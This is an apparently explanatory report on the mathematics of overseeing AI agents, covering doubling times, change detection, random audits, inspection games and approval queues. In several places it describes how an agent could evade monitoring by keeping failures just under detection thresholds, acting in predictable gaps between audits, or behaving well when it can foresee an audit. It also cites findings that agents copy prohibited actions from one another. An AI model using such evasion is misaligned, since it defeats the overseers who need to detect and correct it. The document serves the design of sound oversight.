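According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, developers build agents that decide how to present their own work, and human oversight is meaningful only if people can see into the loop without relying on the agents. This independent view matters most when an agent hides things on purpose, because it may behave well whenever it can predict an audit.

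### Three agents

Three agents serve as examples. The first refactors code (reorganises a program without changing what it does) in a *sandbox*, a closed environment with no effect on the outside world. The second trades in a market that reacts to its orders. The third works in a group whose members copy entries from one another's memories.

| Premise | Code in a sandbox | Trading | Copied memories |
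|---|---|---|---|
| Errors grow | Perhaps, as new code comes to rely on them | If price changes trigger ever larger trades | If each copy leads to more than one new copy |
| Only the overseer corrects them | No, tests and compilers also do | Not entirely, since other traders may push prices back | Depends on checks before storage |
| Information must arrive during the run | No, review can wait until release | Yes, because trades are final | Yes, if other agents act on the copies |
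| Faster action means faster growth | Possibly, but only inside the sandbox | Only if the market reacts as fast | Only if agents also read more often |
| Reports are faithful | Passing tests may hide a fault | The exchange keeps its own record | A new entry may hide its origin |

**Refactoring code.** *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 1,794 runs by coding agents, in which the first error usually came early and its symptoms much later. In the meantime, other code may come to depend on the error. To measure how fast this dependence grows, an experimenter could plant a fault, let many copies of the agent continue from the same point, and count at regular intervals how many places need changing to remove it. The count has a doubling time only if it rises by equal ratios rather than equal amounts, and only until the fault has reached most of the program.

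Even then, the overseer can discard the sandbox. The theorem therefore sets no minimum rate for watching this agent, although a careless review at the end can still let a fault through. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code. These overseers tested the code and reviewed its results, but often with checks that could not reveal a hidden defect. They were about equally confident whether a task's defects were easy or hard to find. More capacity would have helped them only if they had used it to look for different evidence.

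Suppose a trading agent buys when the price rises. A mistaken purchase pushes the price up by 1%, the agent responds by buying more, and the next rise is g times as large. With g = 0.5, the rises are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which add up to about 2%. With g = 1.2, each rise is 20% larger than the last, so the rises double about every four reactions. If the agent reacts once a second, the doubling time is 3.8 seconds and the theorem requires 0.26 bits per second.

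The doubling time therefore depends on both the agent and the market, and it can appear suddenly if other traders withdraw and each order moves the price further. An experimenter could measure it by running a simulated market twice with the same random events, adding one small order to the second run, and plotting the logarithm of the difference between the runs over time. If the plot is a straight upward line, its slope gives the doubling time. The result's accuracy depends on how well the simulation models other traders, and a limit on the agent's holdings stops the growth however fast it is.

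**Copied memories.** This agent has the clearest doubling time. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled how a false statement spreads among agents that read one another's messages. In each round, an agent that relies on the statement drops it with probability δ and passes it to each reader with probability β. While few agents rely on it, their number grows per round by a factor of about:

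(1 − δ) + β·ρ(A)

Here ρ(A) measures how strongly the network feeds messages back into itself. If n agents all read one another, it equals n − 1. For a decentralised network, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. With these values, among four agents that all read one another, the number relying on a false statement would grow by a factor of 2.1 per round, doubling in slightly less than one round. After two doublings, all four would rely on it and the growth would end.

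In a one-way chain, where each agent reads only the one before it, ρ(A) is zero and there is no doubling time. The statement can still reach every agent, one round at a time. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, a planted error reached all agents in five of six systems, including some with reviewers. So an error can spread through a whole group without growing exponentially, and the data-rate theorem would not predict it.

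How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In one system with a central supervisor, an error planted in the supervisor reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached 9.7% of them. An average doubling time for the network would hide this difference.

An experimenter could measure the doubling time directly by planting a harmless false statement in one memory, counting the agents that rely on it after each round, and fitting a line to the logarithm of the count before it levels off. The slope gives the doubling time in rounds, and multiplying that time by the length of a round converts it into seconds.

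The count must include errors that agents derive again from their own records. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this *error reproduction*. An agent follows a faulty rule, records the resulting faulty actions, and later infers the same rule from the record, so deleting the original rule may not end the error. The paper stresses that errors aren't always amplified. In one test, storing inferred rules alongside the records cut one model's success rate from 20% to 7%, but raised another's from 52% to 56%.

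Experiments with planted errors also can't measure how often errors arise on their own. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that agents took prohibited actions in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% after receiving the record of an agent that was already taking such actions. They didn't observe this behaviour starting and spreading by itself.

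Looking inside a model doesn't yet give a better measurement. *Chaos in reason* (2026) slightly disturbed a language model's internal state and tracked how far it moved from that of an undisturbed copy. At first both copies produced the same words, and the distance sometimes shrank. Once their words differed, the distance jumped. These jumps prevented a reliable overall estimate of how fast the distance grows. The distance also doesn't measure harm, since two differently worded answers may have the same effect.

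### Wallace and sudden collapse

Rodrick Wallace has extended the data-rate theorem to thinking systems, including weapons that choose their own targets. *Canonical instabilities of autonomous weapons under fog-of-war constraints* concludes that when information is limited, fully autonomous weapons will suddenly collapse into a state where "all possible targets are enemies".

The original theorem doesn't imply a sudden collapse. In the earlier recursion, where errors double at each step, control gets steadily worse as the average rate falls toward the threshold of 1 bit per step, and it fails slowly just below it. A rate of 1.1 bits keeps the controller's uncertainty at about 15 times the width of the disturbance, and 1.01 bits keeps it at about 145 times. At 0.99 bits, the uncertainty grows by 0.7% per step and takes 100 steps to double.

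The suddenness must therefore come from something Wallace adds. *Carl von Clausewitz, the Fog-of-War, and the AI Revolution* (Wallace, 2018) combines the theorem with ideas from physics such as phase transitions, free energy and symmetry breaking. Water freezes abruptly because of how its molecules interact. Applying this to a weapon requires showing that its decisions have a similar structure, which the data-rate theorem can't do, so the claim that real weapons would collapse suddenly is a hypothesis.

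The predicted end state also depends on how the weapon's designers weigh its errors. Suppose one contact in 100 is hostile and the weapon has no information about which. Attacking everything is the better policy only if missing an enemy counts as more than 99 times as bad as attacking a friend or bystander. Otherwise the weapon should hold its fire. A shortage of information makes a system fall back on a fixed response, but that weighting determines which one. Wallace also points out that skilled human operators have repeatedly attacked their own side under such conditions, so the shortage isn't unique to machines.

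Azevedo extends information theory to delegated work more cautiously. His model specifies the error rates of reviewed and unreviewed outputs and how much review the budget allows. He proves a capacity formula for reviewers who follow a fixed rule, but leaves open the case of reviewers who adapt to what they see. Anyone can check whether a real workflow fits these assumptions.

Oversight could still collapse suddenly for other reasons. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (Li and Lu, 2026) models oversight as losing coverage through staff turnover and changes to the system, so that it needs continuing investment to make up the loss. If coverage falls below the range of behaviour it has to handle, an additional erosion sets in. When that erosion is strong and abrupt enough, a small cut in investment can make working oversight fail, and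 restoring it then takes much more investment than maintaining it would have.

The collapse here follows from the erosion term that Li and Lu assume, not from any limit on data rate. Plausibly, overwhelmed reviewers leave or stop reading carefully, and the backlog then grows faster. Li and Lu acknowledge that nobody has yet measured a highly capable deployed system past this tipping point.

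## Sampling: how often to look, and at what

An overseer who can't follow everything an agent does has to look at part of it and infer the rest. Theorems about signals and statistical tests show how often to look and how long a problem can go unnoticed, but each assumes something about how the agent's behaviour changes.

### How often people look at a dial

The oldest of these results applies to a quantity that fluctuates at a limited speed, such as the size of a trading position. If the quantity contains no oscillation faster than W cycles per second, an overseer can reconstruct it completely from evenly spaced observations taken more than 2W times per second. The threshold 2W is called the *Nyquist rate*. If a position swings up and down once a minute, an overseer who checks it exactly once a minute sees the same value every time and may conclude that it isn't changing.

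This theorem doesn't apply to a single harmful payment, which can happen between two looks without showing up in either. It also assumes exact readings, and because it is about reconstructing the signal, it doesn't guarantee that anyone can react in time.

John Senders, a pioneer of attention research, used the sampling theorem in 1964 to predict how often people look at instruments. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) describe his experiments in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over thirty days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. The pointers moved at random, with top frequencies between 0.08 and 0.64 cycles per second. The students glanced at a dial with top frequency W about 0.05 + 2.44W times a second, close to the Nyquist rate of 2W.

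With six dials, however, five other students followed the line 0.18 + 0.61W. The frequencies of the six dials add up to 1.2 cycles per second, the same as for the four, so both sets have Nyquist rates that add up to 2.4 glances a second. According to the fitted lines, the students with four dials made about 3.1 glances a second and those with six only 1.8. The six-dial group also divided its glances differently, looking at the slowest dial three times as often as the theorem requires and at the fastest half as often as it requires. One explanation is that they forgot where the slow pointers were and had to check again.

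Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 people and a modern eye tracker, and got similar averages. They also found that people looked at the dials at irregular intervals. Whether someone looked at a dial depended on its pointer's position and speed at that moment.

To divide their attention effectively among several dials, people must notice a fast pointer before looking straight at it. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) tested this in *Expectancy or Salience?* by hiding every dial except the one a person was looking at. The 33 participants then no longer divided their attention effectively. A person who oversees six agents through six separate logs has a similar problem, because an unopened log gives no hint that something in it is changing quickly. A display showing all six agents' activity at once might help more than an instruction to check each log regularly.

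### When looking has a cost

Senders's students had no other task, but an overseer usually does. Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, worked out how long a supervisor who resets the controls after each look should wait between looks to get the most value overall. His method estimates the value of a look in advance by averaging over everything it might reveal, taking into account how each result would change the supervisor's decision.

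A simple model shows the trade-off. Each look costs 8 units and lets the supervisor return the error to zero. Between looks the error drifts at random, so that its mean square grows by 1 every minute, and each unit of squared error costs 1 unit per minute. With T minutes between looks, the average cost per minute is:

8/T + T/2

This is lowest at T = 4. If a look costs four times as much, the best interval doubles to 8 minutes.

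If the error also doubles every minute on its own, the best interval is 1.7 minutes, and making each look take four times as much effort lengthens it only to 2.4 minutes. The high effort of looking is therefore a poor reason to look rarely at an agent whose errors grow exponentially, even though it is a good reason when they only drift.

Sheridan and Rouse asked people to predict a randomly driven signal and found that they tended to avoid long prediction intervals, even when long ones were optimal. Like the extra glances at the slow dials, this result suggests that overseers may spend too much time on the agents that change least.

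### Noticing that an agent has changed

Often the overseer only wants to know when an agent starts to behave differently, rather than to track a quantity. Statisticians call this problem *quickest change detection*. Observations follow one probability distribution before the change and another afterwards. The aim is to raise an alarm soon after the change without raising too many before it.

Suppose that 1% of an agent's commands normally fail, and that after something goes wrong 5.5% fail. A single failure proves little, since failures also happen on good days. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain how the *CuSum* method, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up such weak evidence:

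1. For each command, calculate the logarithm of how much likelier the result is after the change than before it. A failure scores ln(5.5/1), or +1.70, and a success scores ln(94.5/99), or −0.047.
2. Add the score to a running total, but reset the total to zero whenever it would become negative.
3. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

While the agent behaves normally, the average score is negative and the total stays near zero. After the change, the average score is about +0.05 and the total climbs. The average after the change is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the new distribution from the old, which measures how much evidence of the change one observation provides. It is given here in *nats* (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

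A threshold of ln γ keeps false alarms at least γ observations apart on average. Since the total climbs by D nats per observation after the change, the delay is roughly:

delay ≈ ln γ / D observations

Gary Lorden proved that when false alarms are rare, no method can have a much shorter worst-case detection delay than CuSum. George Moustakides later proved that CuSum is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion. At 0.05 nats per observation and one false alarm per million observations, the delay is ln(1,000,000)/0.05, or about 276 observations.

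If the agent takes 10 actions a second and the overseer samples 1% of them, 276 observations take about 46 minutes. In that time the agent takes more than 27,000 actions, and an error that doubles every ten minutes grows 24-fold. The delay depends strongly on how large the change is:

| Failure rate after the change | Nats per observation | Observations needed | Delay at 1% sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
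| 1.5% | 0.0011 | 12,600 | 35 hours |
| 5.5% | 0.05 | 276 | 46 minutes |
| 20% | 0.43 | 32 | 5 minutes |

Tolerating more false alarms helps little, because the delay depends on the logarithm of their rate. Allowing one per thousand observations instead of one per million halves the delay to 23 minutes, but a false alarm then comes about every three hours instead of every 116 days. Checking more actions helps much more. An overseer who checks every action, and still accepts one false alarm per 116 days, notices the change in 37 seconds.

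Better evidence also shortens the delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same bound to a language model that starts to make things up. It estimates that a signal made of 33 measurements provides about 3.5 nats per token, 70 times as much as the failed commands. If one false alarm per hundred tokens is acceptable, the formula gives a delay of 1.3 tokens, though it isn't accurate for such short delays. In Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations of a related method, a refined version of the formula predicted a delay of 10.3 observations, but the average was 6.9. When they made false alarms much rarer, it predicted 30.2 and the average was 27.6.

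The theorem assumes that the overseer knows both distributions, that observations are independent and that the change lasts. If the agent misbehaves for only ten minutes, a 1% sample contains about 60 observations from that period, which provide on average 3 of the 13.8 nats needed. An agent that deliberately keeps its failure rate at 1.5% can misbehave for more than a day before it is detected.

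### Whether the alarm comes in time

Whether 46 minutes is too long depends on how much time the overseer has. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, put this into a formula in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They model an agent whose level of risk starts to drift towards a limit. The *escape time* is the distance to the limit divided by the speed of the drift, and oversight can keep the agent within the limit only if:

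detection delay + reaction time < escape time

Their delay formula is the one above, except that it multiplies the number of observations by the interval between looks and adds half an interval because the change usually happens between two looks.

In the paper's example, a monitor checks a trading agent every tenth of a second. Each check provides 0.2 nats of information, and the false-alarm level is one in a thousand. Detection takes 3.5 seconds and an automatic brake needs another 0.05, for a total of 3.55 seconds. The agent's leverage is 2 units below its limit and rises by 0.1 units a second, so it would take 20 seconds to reach the limit, well after the brake has acted.

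Nagaraj and Lee call their inequality a Nyquist condition, but it has a different basis from the sampling theorem and can be much stricter. If the limit is 20 seconds away and the monitor needs about 35 looks to gather enough evidence, it has to look at least once every 0.57 seconds. Looking every ten seconds, or even every second, would be too slow.

The example also depends on the brake being automatic. If a person needs a minute to respond, the agent reaches the limit first, no matter how fast the monitor is. And if the false-alarm level is a rate per look, as in Lorden's theory, a monitor that looks ten times a second raises a false alarm about every 100 seconds. A program can handle alarms that often, but a person would soon stop responding to them. Reducing false alarms to one a day raises the total to 6.9 seconds, which is still fast enough.

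When an error grows exponentially, its escape time is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed to reach the limit. A limit 1,000 times the initial error is about ten doublings away. An overseer with a 46-minute delay would be in time if the error doubled every ten minutes, but not if it doubled every minute. Doubling the limit adds only one doubling time to the escape time.

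Because the drift is partly random, the agent may reach the limit early. When the total delay equals the escape time, in the model, the agent has about a one-half or greater chance of having already crossed the limit, so a safe system needs a margin. Nagaraj and Lee chose all their numbers for illustration and have not fitted them to real agents. The condition applies only to gradual drift that somebody can still stop. The next section covers actions that take effect at once and can't be undone.

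What the monitor looks at matters as much as how often it looks. Nagaraj and Lee describe a coding agent whose monitors count destructive commands without recording their targets. If the agent switches from deleting files in a scratch copy to deleting them in the main copy at the same rate, each look provides zero nats of information about the switch. The detection delay is then infinite at any sampling rate, and adding more monitors of the same kind doesn't help.

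They also recommend watching what an agent attempts as well as what happens. If a spending cap blocks every excessive order, the account looks normal even though the agent keeps trying to exceed the cap. A monitor that records attempted orders detects these attempts immediately.

### Looking more after a warning

A fixed sampling rate takes more observations than necessary while everything is normal and too few once something seems wrong. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, proposed a version of CuSum in which the evidence so far determines when to sample. Every observation is sampled while the running total is positive. When a reassuring observation takes the total below zero, sampling stops, the total rises by a small fixed step for each skipped observation, and sampling resumes once the total is back at zero.

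*Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection in a Decentralized System* (2014) illustrates the method with a step of 0.05 and a lowest possible total of −0.5, so even a very reassuring observation allows the overseer to skip at most ten observations. The method raises no more false alarms than ordinary CuSum with the same threshold, because its total is never higher.

In simulations, it did much better than tossing a coin to decide whether to look, with the same observation budget. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) reports that a related method cut observation by more than half while keeping the detection delay within 10% of the delay when looking at everything. These results are for simulated data with known distributions. An agent that could predict the pauses in observation could misbehave during them, so an overseer who suspects deliberate evasion should add some random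 looks.

Some evidence suggests that real agents' recent errors help to predict their next ones. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) tested this on logs of coding agents and on a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with competing objectives. In both, a model that used past errors predicted new ones better than a model that had the same information about the task but did not use past errors.

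The improvement on the benchmark was small, at 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions. Someone who knew only that about 3% of the decisions were failures would face about 135 nats of uncertainty per 1,000 decisions. The coding result is based on 52 errors in 78 sessions, and the labels are provisional.

Errors may also cluster because some sessions are harder than others, without one error causing the next. An error is a warning in either case, so the reason for the clustering hardly matters when deciding when to look. It does matter for the benefit of stepping in, because correcting an error prevents later ones only if it would have caused them. Yan and colleagues assume in their model that checking reduces the spread of errors and that the supervisor learns of each error immediately, but a supervisor who samples 1% of actions would miss most of these warnings.

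### Letting silence carry information

In the schemes described so far, the overseer decides when to look. In *event-triggered reporting*, a sensor next to the agent watches continuously and sends a message only when something noteworthy happens. *Quickest Change Detection in Adaptive Censoring Sensor Networks* (2015) studies this kind of arrangement for sensors that are allowed to send only a limited share of their observations.

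In the failing-commands example, the sensor could send a message only when a command fails. In normal times it would report 1% of actions, the same share that the overseer sampled at random before. But the overseer could then count every unreported action as a success, subtract 0.047 for it, and reconstruct the complete CuSum total. This reduces the delay from 46 minutes to 37 seconds. The sensor still has to inspect every action, which takes little effort when looking for failed commands but not when looking for questionable judgements.

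The timing of a message can also carry more information than its content. For an error that doubles every ten minutes, the data-rate theorem requires more than 6 bits an hour. Suppose a sensor checks the error every second and sends one bit, giving its direction, when it reaches a set size. If disturbances are about a sixty-fourth of that size, the sensor sends roughly one bit an hour. When the bit arrives, the overseer knows the error's size and direction and can cancel it.

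Sending only one bit an hour is consistent with the theorem, because the limit applies to all the information that reaches the overseer, including what the overseer learns from silence. In each second without an alert, the overseer learns that the error is still small. If an alert is equally likely in any of the 3,600 seconds of an hour, the pattern of alerts and silences carries about 13 bits an hour. The transmitted bit, which gives the direction of the error, brings the total to about 14, well above the 6 required.

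This works only if messages arrive promptly or after a known delay. If delays vary so much that the overseer can tell only which ten-minute period an alert was sent in, the pattern carries about 4 bits an hour. Adding the direction brings the total to about 5 bits, which is no longer enough, so the sensor would have to send more messages.

If the sensor breaks, the overseer goes on subtracting 0.047 for every silent action, so a dead sensor looks like a perfect agent.

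How soon the overseer can notice a broken sensor depends on how often a working one reports. If the agent takes 10 actions a second and 1% of them fail, a working sensor sends about six reports a minute, and the chance of a silent minute is about 0.24%. An overseer who initially put the chance of a broken sensor at 1% should raise it to 81% after one silent minute. But if a sensor reports only serious incidents, which happen once a month, the overseer learns almost nothing from a silent day about whether the sensor works.

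The usual remedy is a *heartbeat*, a short message the sensor sends at fixed times to confirm that it is still running. With a heartbeat every minute, a failed sensor can go unnoticed for about a minute. But a heartbeat shows only that the sensor can send messages. To test whether it still recognises a harmful action, the overseer has to plant a harmless imitation of one and check whether the sensor reports it.

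### Random audits

Where no sensor can tell good actions from bad, someone has to examine a sample in detail. If an auditor picks 1% of actions at random and recognises every bad one he sees, he catches a single bad act with a probability of 1%. The chance of catching at least one of n bad acts is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If an overseer examines a random 1% of an agent's acts and recognises every bad act he examines, he has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 bad acts. On average, 99 bad acts go through before the first one he catches. If he recognises only half of the bad acts he examines, his chance of catching at least one of the 300 falls to 78%, and it takes 600 bad acts to bring it back to 95%.

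The same arithmetic lets an auditor estimate how common bad actions are. If he examines 300 random actions and finds nothing wrong, he can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are bad. But for an agent that takes 10 actions a second, 1% would be 8,640 bad actions a day.

The timing of looks matters if an agent may try to avoid them. Nagaraj and Lee compare several ways of scheduling monitors. With ten monitors that each look once a minute on average, their formulas give:

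| Schedule | Longest gap in a day | Can an agent predict the gaps? |
|---|---|---|
| All ten look at the same time | 60 seconds | Yes |
| One look every six seconds | 6 seconds | Yes |
| One look at a random moment in each six-second slot | at most 12 seconds | Only roughly |
| Each monitor looks at random times | about 57 seconds | No |

All four schedules provide the same amount of evidence per minute, so an overseer detects a lasting change about equally fast on average with any of them, apart from the wait for the first look. They differ in how long a brief violation can stay hidden. Nagaraj and Lee recommend the third schedule, which limits the gaps between looks but keeps each look's exact timing unpredictable.

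Audits can also prevent bad acts if whoever is being audited wants to avoid getting caught. Suppose a violation gains the agent 1 unit if nobody notices and costs it F units if somebody does. With an audit rate p, violations don't pay if:

p·F > (1 − p)·1

At a rate of 1%, the penalty must be more than 99 times the gain. If the largest possible penalty is only 20 times the gain, the auditor must examine at least 4.8% of actions.

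Game theorists study such situations as *inspection games*, in which the inspector also has an incentive to skip inspections. Suppose an inspection costs the overseer 1 unit and prevents the harm from any violation, while an undetected violation costs him 1,000. If the agent never broke the rules, the overseer would save money by not inspecting, but if he never inspected, the agent would always break them.

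In the only stable outcome, both act at random. The overseer inspects just often enough that the agent gains nothing on average by breaking the rules, which is 1% of the time if F is 99. The agent breaks the rules just often enough to make inspections barely worthwhile, which is one time in a thousand. With a larger penalty, the overseer inspects less, but the agent breaks the rules just as often.

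The overseer can do better by visibly committing in advance to an audit rate slightly above 1%. If he can't quietly lower the rate when nothing seems to happen, a rational agent has no reason to break the rules.

This theory was made for people and firms. It applies to an AI agent only if the agent considers the risk of getting caught and has something to lose, such as its permissions or its chance of reaching its goal. Deterrence doesn't prevent unintentional mistakes.

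Sampling also can't protect against a single disaster. Auditing 1% of actions misses a single disastrous act 99% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it requires auditing 95% of actions. Even then, an audit after the act can detect it but not prevent it. Deterrence also fails if the agent gains more from the act than any penalty could take away.

Concentrating audits on the dangerous kinds of action can help. If every act that could cause a disaster belongs to a recognisable tenth of all actions, such as transfers of money out of the company, an auditor can examine 10% of that tenth with the same effort as 1% of all actions. He then has a 95% chance of catching at least one bad act if there are 29 of them, whereas auditing 1% of all actions would give him that chance only if there were about 300. But if he never examines the other actions, he won't discover any dangerous ones he left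 off his list.

### Where to spend scarce reviews

An overseer with several agents or kinds of task has to divide a limited number of reviews among them. Eisma and colleagues' 2018 paper describes an early answer by Carbonell, who treated instruments as a queue waiting for a pilot's attention. The pilot should look next at the instrument with the highest risk, which is the probability that it has crossed its limit multiplied by the harm of missing that. The probability rises the longer the instrument goes unwatched. If one agent's risk grows ten times as fast as another's, the second has to go unwatched ten times as long before the overseer should review it next.

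Azevedo proposes a different rule in *Minimal Oversight*, whose minimum review capacity the first section described. The rule divides work among kinds of task. For a kind of task at which the agent succeeds with probability σ without correction, α is the share of the work that the agent handles under supervision. The rule chooses the shares that minimise a total cost and still deliver a required amount of correct work. The solution is:

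α = (λ/2)·σ·√(σ(1 − σ)), up to a maximum that depends on how far the agent has earned trust

Here λ rises until the work meets the target. Azevedo calls this *water-filling*, after Shannon's method of dividing transmission power among channels, in which a common "water level" sets each channel's share. The formula gives the largest share to tasks the agent gets right 75% of the time, and less to tasks where it does much better or much worse.

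Azevedo explains this by saying that reviews of very reliable work rarely find errors, while very poor work needs redoing anyway. The first point is a good reason to review reliable work less. But α measures how much work the agent receives, which the paper distinguishes from the share that a person reviews.

The difference leads to odd results. Suppose two kinds of task are equally common, the agent succeeds at 75% of one kind and 99% of the other, and it must complete half of all tasks correctly. The rule gives the agent 95% of the tasks it is worse at and only 29% of those it is better at.

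This follows from two assumptions about cost. The first is that cost grows with the square of α, so doubling the share quadruples the cost. This spreads the work out and is plausible if supervision gets harder as volume grows. The second is that cost also includes the factor 1/√(σ(1 − σ)), which comes from the *Fisher metric*, a measure of how easily data can distinguish one success rate from a slightly different one. With this factor, supervised work costs more than four times as much at a 99% success rate as at 75%.

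Azevedo gives no evidence that supervision costs behave this way. Without the second factor, the rule would give the agent 49% of the less reliable tasks and 64% of the more reliable ones. The optimisation is correct for the assumed cost, but an organisation would have to measure its own costs before using the result.

The rule also leaves out how much harm an error does. Suppose a reviewer catches 65% of the errors in the work he reads. In a hundred reviews, he catches about 16 errors on tasks the agent gets right 75% of the time, and fewer than one on tasks it gets right 99% of the time. If all errors are equally harmful, he should start with the 75% tasks. But if an error on a 99% task does 100 times as much harm, he prevents four times as much harm by reviewing the 99% tasks.

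Azevedo's argument for sampling the agent's output before anyone corrects it doesn't depend on the cost formula. If an agent is right two times in three and a reviewer catches and fixes 70% of its errors, 90% of the finished work is correct. Anyone who judges the agent by the finished work overestimates its success rate by 35%, an effect that Azevedo calls *masking*. If the overseer then cuts back on reviews because the results look good, more errors will remain in the finished work.

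Old samples also become less informative as the agent and its tasks change. In Azevedo's model, the estimate of an agent's success rate moves towards the true rate with each new observation and back towards a cautious starting value as old records lose relevance. If the starting value is zero and ten observations arrive for every two that expire, an agent that is right 80% of the time gets an estimate of only 67%. With 100 observations for every two that expire, the estimate is 78%. Rare sampling can therefore make a good agent look unreliable to an overseer who starts from distrust, or a bad agent look better than it is to one who starts from trust.

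## Approval gates, pauses and actions that cannot be undone

Sampling leaves the agent running at full speed. Overseers can't read a thousand times faster, but an operator can make the agent act less often, wait for permission or stop when something looks wrong.

### Five ways to slow an agent

A *rate limit* caps how many actions an agent may take in a given time. Suppose each action enlarges existing errors by 1%, the agent takes 20 actions a second, and its overseer needs a minute to react. The errors grow about 150,000-fold in that minute, but only 1.8-fold if the agent is limited to one action a second. A rate limit doesn't help with the network agent from the first section. That agent changes only one setting a day, but other machines spread its mistakes.

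*Staged execution* suits that agent better. The operator lets a new setting reach one machine, then 10, then 100, with an hour between stages. A fault can then spread at most tenfold an hour, which is a doubling time of 18 minutes instead of 1 minute. The data-rate theorem's minimum falls from 60 bits an hour to 3.3. This works only if the machines can't copy the setting outside the stages and the fault becomes visible within the hour.

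*Reversible execution* keeps the means to undo an action, such as a backup or the previous version of a program. It lets the overseer react later, though it doesn't slow the error. This works only if the backup survives and the damage stays inside the system, since restoring a database doesn't recall an email already sent.

An *approval gate* is a point where an action waits until the overseer allows it. An *automatic pause* stops the agent when a measurement crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to notice.

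| Design | Growth rate of errors | Delay | Number of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Falls, if the agent's own actions spread the error | Unchanged | Falls |
| Staged execution | Falls to the pace of the stages | Unchanged | One per stage |
| Reversible execution | Unchanged | Overseer can afford a longer one | Unchanged |
| Approval gate | Zero for the waiting action | Comes before the action instead of after it | One per gated action |
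| Automatic pause | Zero, if the error can't grow without the agent | Overseer can afford a longer one | One per pause |

### A gate is a queue

Suppose a reviewer can handle 60 requests an hour. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random and review times vary randomly around an average of one minute. If μ is the number of reviews the reviewer can do per hour and λ the number of requests per hour, the average time from request to answer is:

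1/(μ − λ) hours

| Requests per hour | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 6 minutes |
| 55 | 12 minutes |
| 59 | 1 hour |
| 61 | none, because the backlog grows without end |

At 50 requests an hour the reviewer is idle a sixth of the time, yet requests still wait because they arrive in bunches and the reviewer can't save idle minutes for later. Delays are shorter when reviews vary less in length. If each review took exactly one minute, the average time from request to decision would be 3.5 minutes at 50 requests an hour and about half an hour at 59. Two reviewers can also reduce delays by sharing a queue. The average is 6 minutes when each has a separate queue of 50 requests an hour, and 3.3 minutes when they share one queue of 100.

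The jump between 59 and 61 requests applies to the long run. An eight-hour shift that starts with an empty queue ends with about 20 unanswered requests in the first case and about 29 in the second. A manager who looks at a single day could easily miss that one of these gates is failing.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *AI Space Physics*, apply the same reasoning to organisations of AI agents. The paper is about rules for such organisations and has nothing to do with outer space. If B is the backlog, A the number of new items in a period and R the number the reviewers can handle, then:

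B(next) = max(0, B + A − R)

The backlog stays bounded only if the average of A does not exceed R, and with random arrivals the average must be strictly below R. Romanchuk and Bondar name two remedies, slowing the agents' expansion or adding review capacity. Under pressure, reviewers may instead approve without reading (see the section on human capacity), so the backlog looks manageable even though the gate no longer works.

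The paper's main text instead requires that the risk from what the agents can do grow no faster than review capacity, up to a conversion factor. Under this condition, an organisation with a fixed number of reviewers could never give its agents new powers. Under the queue model, it could do so at a steady pace, provided the reviewers kept up. The queue model is more plausible because a backlog depends on how much work arrives and how much the reviewers can do, whether or not their number is growing.

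For a backlog to grow without limit, agents must also keep sending requests while earlier ones wait. If each agent stops until it gets an answer, the backlog can't exceed the number of agents. Suppose 20 agents each work for ten minutes between requests, and one reviewer needs a minute per request. The reviewer can answer each agent at most once every 20 minutes, so the agents spend at least half their time waiting, which slows them to a rate the reviewer can handle.

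### What a clearer display can do

Better displays shorten each review. In a test of *AgentGUI* (2026), a display for following long agent runs, eight people answered questions about what an agent had done. They averaged 90 seconds per question, versus 145 with an existing display. If approvals took equally long, a reviewer could handle 40 an hour instead of about 25. With 24 requests an hour, the average time from request to answer would fall from 72 minutes to less than 4. A modest gain in speed can therefore greatly reduce delays when a reviewer is close to capacity, but it can't make up for an agent that acts a thousand times faster than its reviewer.

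In *RELIC*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw this remaining gap when people worked alongside a group of coding agents. They compared two displays, both with an assistant program called a secretary. One kept the agents' tasks, reviews and rules in full view. In the other, the secretary summarised them, pointed out what needed a human decision and supplied the evidence on request. Four members of the team who had not helped build the system tried both and found the second easier to follow.

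The agents kept working while a person read or thought, and sometimes another agent with enough authority settled a question before the person had answered it. Pausing the whole group prevented this, but the agents then had to wait for the human each time. The evidence is only four people's experience, but it suggests that a summary can help a person understand a situation without speeding up their decision.

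### A five-second pause and a 45-minute failure

Financial markets faced this problem before AI agents did. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the two US market regulators, reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September.

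At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell about $4.1 billion worth of E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell 75,000 contracts at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders then began passing contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell by 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

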